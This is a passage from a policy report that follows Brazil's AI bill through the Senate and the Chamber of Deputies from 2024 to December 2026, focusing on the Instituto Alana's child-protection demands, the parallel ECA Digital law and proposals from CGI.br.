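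The Senate removed the whole category, but it could have excluded only decisions about lawful speech and kept the duty to assess the effects of autoplay and endless scrolling. A regulator who supervises how platforms rank posts could end up influencing which opinions people see, and Congress may reasonably want to settle that question openly in a separate law. Autoplay and endless scrolling have little to do with opinions, and a platform can assess whether its feed keeps 12-year-olds awake without anyone judging the content of the videos.

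On 27 November Senator Nelsinho Trad proposed an amendment with safety measures for chatbots. Gomes rejected it the next day, saying that the subject deserved hearings and perhaps its own law, but the lists of 3 and 5 December show it as partly accepted. The amendment appears in the log only by number, so it is unclear from the log which part was accepted.

### The votes of 5 and 10 December

The CTIA approved Gomes's text on 5 December. Senators had submitted 198 amendments to the committee and withdrawn four. The final report incorporated 27 in full and nearly 60 in part. Brasil de Fato reported that the vote was symbolic and followed an agreement between the parties. In a symbolic vote, the chair asks those in favour to stay as they are, and only those who object have their votes recorded. According to the Senado Federal (2024) transcript of the meeting, the committee's president thanked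 Pacheco for working personally towards a consensus.

The full Senate approved urgent treatment of the bill the same day but put off the debate until 10 December. By then senators had proposed another 45 amendments. They withdrew 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the rest. Party leaders also withdrew their requests to vote on particular clauses separately, which suggests that the agreement held. The Senate approved the text with a wording change in Article 44. Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta recorded their opposition. A second round followed without amendments or a further vote.

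Musicians and actors came to the Senate to press for copyright protection. Brasil de Fato devoted several paragraphs of its account of the day to copyright and did not mention children. Guedes told the site that the text secured a minimum of safety and that the coalition would seek improvements in the Chamber. This claim was probably accurate, though modest for a bill the coalition had supported for more than a year.

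### The approved text and Alana's demands

| What Alana asked for in May 2024 | Result | Article of the approved text |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection of children and adolescents as a principle | Accepted | 3 |
| Adolescents named in the ban on systems that enable sexual abuse material | Accepted | 13 |
| A ban on all autonomous weapons | Accepted | 13 |
| A ban on manipulation that materially distorts behaviour, even without harm | Left out; the ban still requires harmful behaviour | 13 |
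| A ban on profiling children and adolescents for commercial advertising | Left out | None; the bans are in 13 |
| High-risk treatment for systems that children may access | Left out | None; the high-risk list is in 14 |
| A separate section on children, with tasks for the SIA | Left out | None |

The newsletter *Senado aprova Projeto de Lei que regulamenta uso de IA no Brasil* (2024) lists full protection among the principles in Article 3. A principle guides judges and regulators when they interpret other clauses, but it does not by itself require a company to do anything. Brasil de Fato's summary gives the weapons ban without the conditions in the April draft.

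Alana also wanted companies to consider children separately in impact assessments, and regulators to weigh harm to children's development when classifying risk. Neither request is among the seventeen changes Gomes listed in November. Those changes give sector regulators a larger role in impact assessments and move public participation in them to a later stage. They also add freedom of expression to the criteria for high risk.

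The accepted clauses match Alana's wording, but that does not prove Alana caused them. In August 2023, nine months before Alana's submission, Azevedo and colleagues had asked the Senate to name children in the bill. Senator Alessandro Vieira proposed an amendment on children and adolescents as people in development on 11 June 2024, and Gomes partly accepted it a week later. Vieira proposed another on 8 July, on the list of bans, and Gomes credited this second amendment when he widened the protection of children in November. Vieira may have read Alana's table, or he may have reached the same position through his own bill on children's safety online, PL 2628/2022.

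The largest gap concerns the business model that first brought Alana to the subject. A company that profiles a ten-year-old to choose videos and advertisements no longer has to classify its system, and profiling the child for advertising remains legal unless another law forbids it. If a regulator tried to add video recommendations to the high-risk list, the company could argue that the Senate had reserved the matter for separate legislation.

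## The Chamber of Deputies, 2025 and 2026

When the AI bill reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025, the Chamber gave it to a special committee, a temporary body that examines a single bill. Luísa Canziani, a deputy from Paraná, chaired the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, from Paraíba, became its rapporteur. Under the Constitution, if the Chamber amended the bill, it would return to the Senate, which could then only accept or reject the Chamber's changes. Alana therefore had to get any clause it still wanted into the Chamber's version.

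Business groups were prominent from the start. In May 2025 Capital Digital (2025) published a list of requests for hearings. The first request was about competitiveness and innovation, and proposed inviting CNI, the Brazilian AI association, the Central Bank, the OECD and the export promotion agency. The second was about the difficulties companies would have in complying. Alana, which had not had a hearing in the Senate, also got one in the Chamber. The committee also met outside Brasília, at a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November 2025 that Carneiro and Fernandes summarised in *Informação Técnica*.

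### What Alana told the committee

Emanuella Ribeiro Halfeld spoke for Alana on 8 July 2025, not Hartung. Her slides start from Article 227 and the idea that children are especially vulnerable because their capacities are still developing. She illustrated the risks with a news report about fake nudes in Itararé, a town in São Paulo state, and the rise of pornographic deepfakes in schools.

In a 2025 survey, SaferNet Brasil, an online safety organisation, identified 16 such cases in schools, with 72 victims in ten states. The figures appear in a March 2026 technical note by CGI.br, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, whose members come from government, companies, research and civil society. The true number is probably higher, because the survey covers only the cases SaferNet could identify.

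Alana wanted deputies to keep much of the Senate's text, including the commitment to children's full protection in Article 2, the risk-based structure, labels on synthetic content, publication of the conclusions of impact assessments, and liability under consumer law. It also wanted to keep education among the high-risk uses in Article 14. The education clause also covers systems that monitor students, unless the monitoring serves only security. Alana did not object to this exception, which could exclude a school's facial recognition gate from the high-risk category.

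The slides also show that Alana had gained more in the Senate than Gomes's summary of his November changes suggested. Article 15 includes, almost word for word, the criterion on harm to children's development and integrity that Alana proposed in 2024. Regulators can add a use to the high-risk list based on that criterion alone, provided they consider how likely and how serious the harm is. Article 5 requires language suited to the user's age and cognitive capacity, which Alana had also requested.

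### What Alana wanted changed

Some of the changes corrected wording. Alana wanted to restore "absolute priority" to the foundation on vulnerable groups in Article 2, where the Senate had included "full protection" and "best interest" but dropped that phrase. It again asked that the best interests standard in Article 5 apply only to children. It also proposed that the article cover systems that "impact" vulnerable groups, instead of systems intended for those groups. This would close the gap for general services that Alana had left open in 2024.

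The most important correction concerned Article 13, the list of bans. Gomes's November redraft had prohibited systems that make it possible to produce child sexual abuse material, whatever the company intended. In the text the Senate approved, the ban applies only to developing, deploying or using a system "with the purpose of" doing so. The same phrase limits the bans on harmful manipulation, on exploiting vulnerabilities and on predicting who will commit crimes. Alana asked the Chamber to remove the phrase from all four bans. It cited Articles 241-A and 241-C of the ECA, which already make it a crime to distribute sexual images of minors or to fake them.

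CGI.br saw the same problem and gave the example of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 the consumer organisation Idec asked the government to suspend Grok over violations of the rights of children, adolescents and women. CGI.br argued that Grok had produced abusive images but that the ban would not cover it, because xAI had not designed it to do so. The bill does require developers to take measures against such uses. CGI.br proposed that if a regulator proved in formal proceedings that a developer had repeatedly failed to take them, the regulator could reclassify the system as an excessive risk and prohibit it.

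CGI.br's version is probably the better rule, although children may suffer harm several times before a system is banned. Almost any capable image generator makes abuse material possible, so Alana's wording could prohibit a product whose safeguards work well. CGI.br also wanted to ban systems meant to produce nude or sexual images of people without their consent. It pointed out that women are more than 90 per cent of the targets of sexual deepfakes, while the bill's ban protects only minors.

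The Senate had made the preliminary assessment in Article 12 optional, and both organisations proposed changing "may" to "must". CGI.br called the Senate's version contradictory because a risk-based law makes companies responsible for managing risk, but this version did not require them to find out what the risk was. In response to the complaint about cost, CGI.br said the assessment could be a simple check of a product against the lists in the law, perhaps on a regulator's template, with a shorter version for small companies and low-impact systems.

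Alana presented another amendment under the heading of impact assessments specific to children's rights, but the proposed text would not require companies to write a separate assessment. It repeats the 2024 amendment on likely access by children. Alana quoted the adopted EU AI Act in support, but the amendment's wording still follows the broader European draft of 2021.

Alana's position on generative AI had become much more practical. In 2024 it wanted developers to guarantee that a model would never encourage or teach harmful conduct. Now it asked the Chamber to restore an article that, by its account, the Senate had removed in the plenary. The article would require developers to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks before selling a generative system, including risks to the rights of children and adolescents, and to give regulators the evidence on request. For AI companions,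 this is probably the most useful clause on Alana's list, because a company can foresee that a lonely 13-year-old may come to depend on a character that is always available, and can test for that before release.

Article 16, which governs additions to the high-risk list, provides for public participation in general terms but expressly guarantees a hearing only to the affected industries. Alana wanted the people affected to have the same guarantee. It also asked for the return of a rule requiring public bodies to consult the population before using high-risk AI that could have discriminatory effects. Its smaller proposals dealt with staff training, accessible technology for people with disabilities, and a more critical kind of digital literacy in schools.

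Its boldest proposal would forbid companies to protect Brazilian children less than children elsewhere, and would make them apply the most protective standard available where protection varied between countries. The idea is attractive when a company offers a safer product elsewhere but not in Brazil. But as drafted, the clause could import foreign laws that Congress has never debated. Australia has since barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms, while Brazilian law lets them hold accounts linked to a guardian's. A court would have to decide which of these rules protects children more.

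Overall, Alana asked for less in 2025 than in 2024. It no longer sought high-risk treatment for everything children may access, or a separate section giving regulators sixteen tasks. It accepted that a ban on manipulation should require harm, which the Senate had made easier by extending the harms covered from health and safety to other fundamental rights. Alana also didn't propose a ban on profiling for advertising, which had been its most important new prohibition a year earlier. By then another bill contained that ban.

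### What ECA Digital settled

That bill, PL 2628/2022 on children's safety online, became Law 15.211 in September 2025. The law, known as ECA Digital, has applied since 17 March 2026. The National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) enforces it and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its group's Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per infringement.

Article 22 prohibits using profiling, emotional analysis, or augmented, extended or virtual reality to target commercial advertising at children and adolescents. The law defines profiling to include inferences about a person's interests, health or wish to buy things. That covers an insecurity inferred from a chatbot conversation, but it is less clear whether it covers an advertisement based only on the user's latest question.

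The law covers online products and services aimed at minors or likely to be accessed by them. Whether access is likely depends on how probable and attractive it is for minors to use the product, how easily they can reach it, and how much risk it poses to their privacy, safety or development. This test is narrower than Alana's "may access", which removes much of the objection about breadth. A popular general chatbot would almost certainly meet the test.

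ECA Digital also addresses how a company should know who is under 18, which Alana's 2024 clause did not cover. Operating systems and app stores must supply apps with a signal of the user's age range, and companies may not use age-check data for other purposes. Providers must also offer protective default settings that limit autoplay and similar features. This covers some of the protection lost when the Senate took recommendation systems off the high-risk list.

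| Alana's demand | Under ECA Digital | What only the AI bill could add |
|---|---|---|
| No profiling or emotional analysis for advertising to minors | Met | Little |
| Duties for general services that minors use | Met for online products and services | Duties for systems that affect minors who never use them |
| Assessment of risks to children | Partly met; providers must manage risks to minors' health and safety | A public algorithmic impact assessment that examines children separately |
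| A ban on systems that enable sexual abuse material | Partly met; providers must remove and report the material | A ban on the system itself |
| Safeguards in school admissions and access to public services | Not met | High-risk duties, explanation of decisions and human review |
| Duties on developers of generative AI | Partly met, where their product is likely to reach minors | Testing before release, including models that other companies build on |

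The division follows from what each law regulates. ECA Digital regulates products that children use, but adults operate the software that ranks a child's application to a school or decides whether her family receives a benefit. She may never learn that it exists. If the AI bill failed, the advertising ban would remain in force, but children would have only the general rules on data protection and discrimination to protect them from these decisions.

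### Feeds, cameras and the position of industry

CGI.br went further than Alana on recommendation systems. It wanted to delete Article 77, which leaves rules on online content to separate legislation. It argued that AI used in content moderation can itself damage freedom of expression, so there is little sense in stopping an AI regulator from acting on it. It accepted that any rules would have to fit with Brazil's internet law, the Marco Civil.

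The deletion would matter for children because a regulator could then use Article 15's criterion on children's development to classify a video feed as high-risk, without first having to argue about whether the Senate had excluded feeds from that category. CGI.br wanted the list to stay open to such additions, but with a technical justification for each one and reasonable time to adapt, conditions that companies had reason to welcome.

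CGI.br also supported the campaign against facial recognition in public places, which Alana had endorsed in 2024. The Senate's text bans live identification except for criminal investigations, missing persons, offenders caught in the act and the recapture of fugitives. CGI.br observed that a camera can catch an offence in progress only if it is already filming everybody. It cited figures from the monitoring project O Panóptico showing 495 active police projects in December 2025, with some 87 million people potentially under surveillance. It proposed deleting the exceptions and leaving any new ones to regulators, under a specific law. The change would help the Black adolescents whom Alana feared the systems would misidentify, though CGI.br's argument was not specifically about minors.

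In an August 2025 study, FIEMG (2025), the federation of industries of Minas Gerais, said that the lack of specific rules created legal uncertainty for companies, and called for clear regulation that promoted innovation without compromising safety and fundamental rights. A mandatory but simple preliminary assessment might satisfy FIEMG, because a company that has classified its product knows its duties. The harder disagreement with industry is likely to be about an open high-risk list, since companies can't plan for duties that a regulator has yet to create.

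### Postponement and the position in December 2026

Part of the delay was over who would enforce the law. In 2025 the federal government sent Congress a companion bill, PL 6.237/2025, which makes ANPD the regulator for any sector that lacks its own. CGI.br explained that the companion bill was meant to fix a possible constitutional defect in the AI bill. Under the Constitution, only the president can propose laws that give duties to federal agencies. If both bills pass in this form, ANPD will coordinate AI regulation as well as enforce ECA Digital, which should reduce conflicts between the two but will give one agency a lot of work.

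Ribeiro's report took longer than supporters had hoped. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote in the week of 9 June 2026. Motta said the report was unfinished, other business was blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate. CGI.br had already asked the Chamber to leave enough time between the release of the new text and the final vote. The request was reasonable, since groups had had about two weeks to respond to Gomes's draft in 2024.

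In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. Ribeiro was still rapporteur on 25 August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) said he was following the subject during the campaign.

Meanwhile, Congress worked on parts of the subject separately. According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill in June that would entitle consumers to transparency, human review of automated decisions and deletion of their data, and would require audits for discrimination. Copyright continued to attract attention, as it had in the Senate. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*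 (2026) reported that specialists and government representatives at a discussion on 3 August wanted AI rules to protect journalism and authors without holding back innovation.

On 1 October 2026 the Chamber was still discussing the AI bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). No vote had been reported by 5 December. That week the Chamber did approve a bill on competition in digital markets. Motta stressed that the approved text forbids any interference with content moderation or freedom of expression (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*, 3 December). If he takes the same view of the AI bill, CGI.br will find it hard to get Article 77 deleted.

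The deputies' term ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, a bill that came from the Senate carries over to the next legislature, but a special committee is dissolved. Unless the Chamber votes before then, the next legislature may need a new committee and a new rapporteur, and Alana would have to make its case again to deputies who did not hear it in July 2025.
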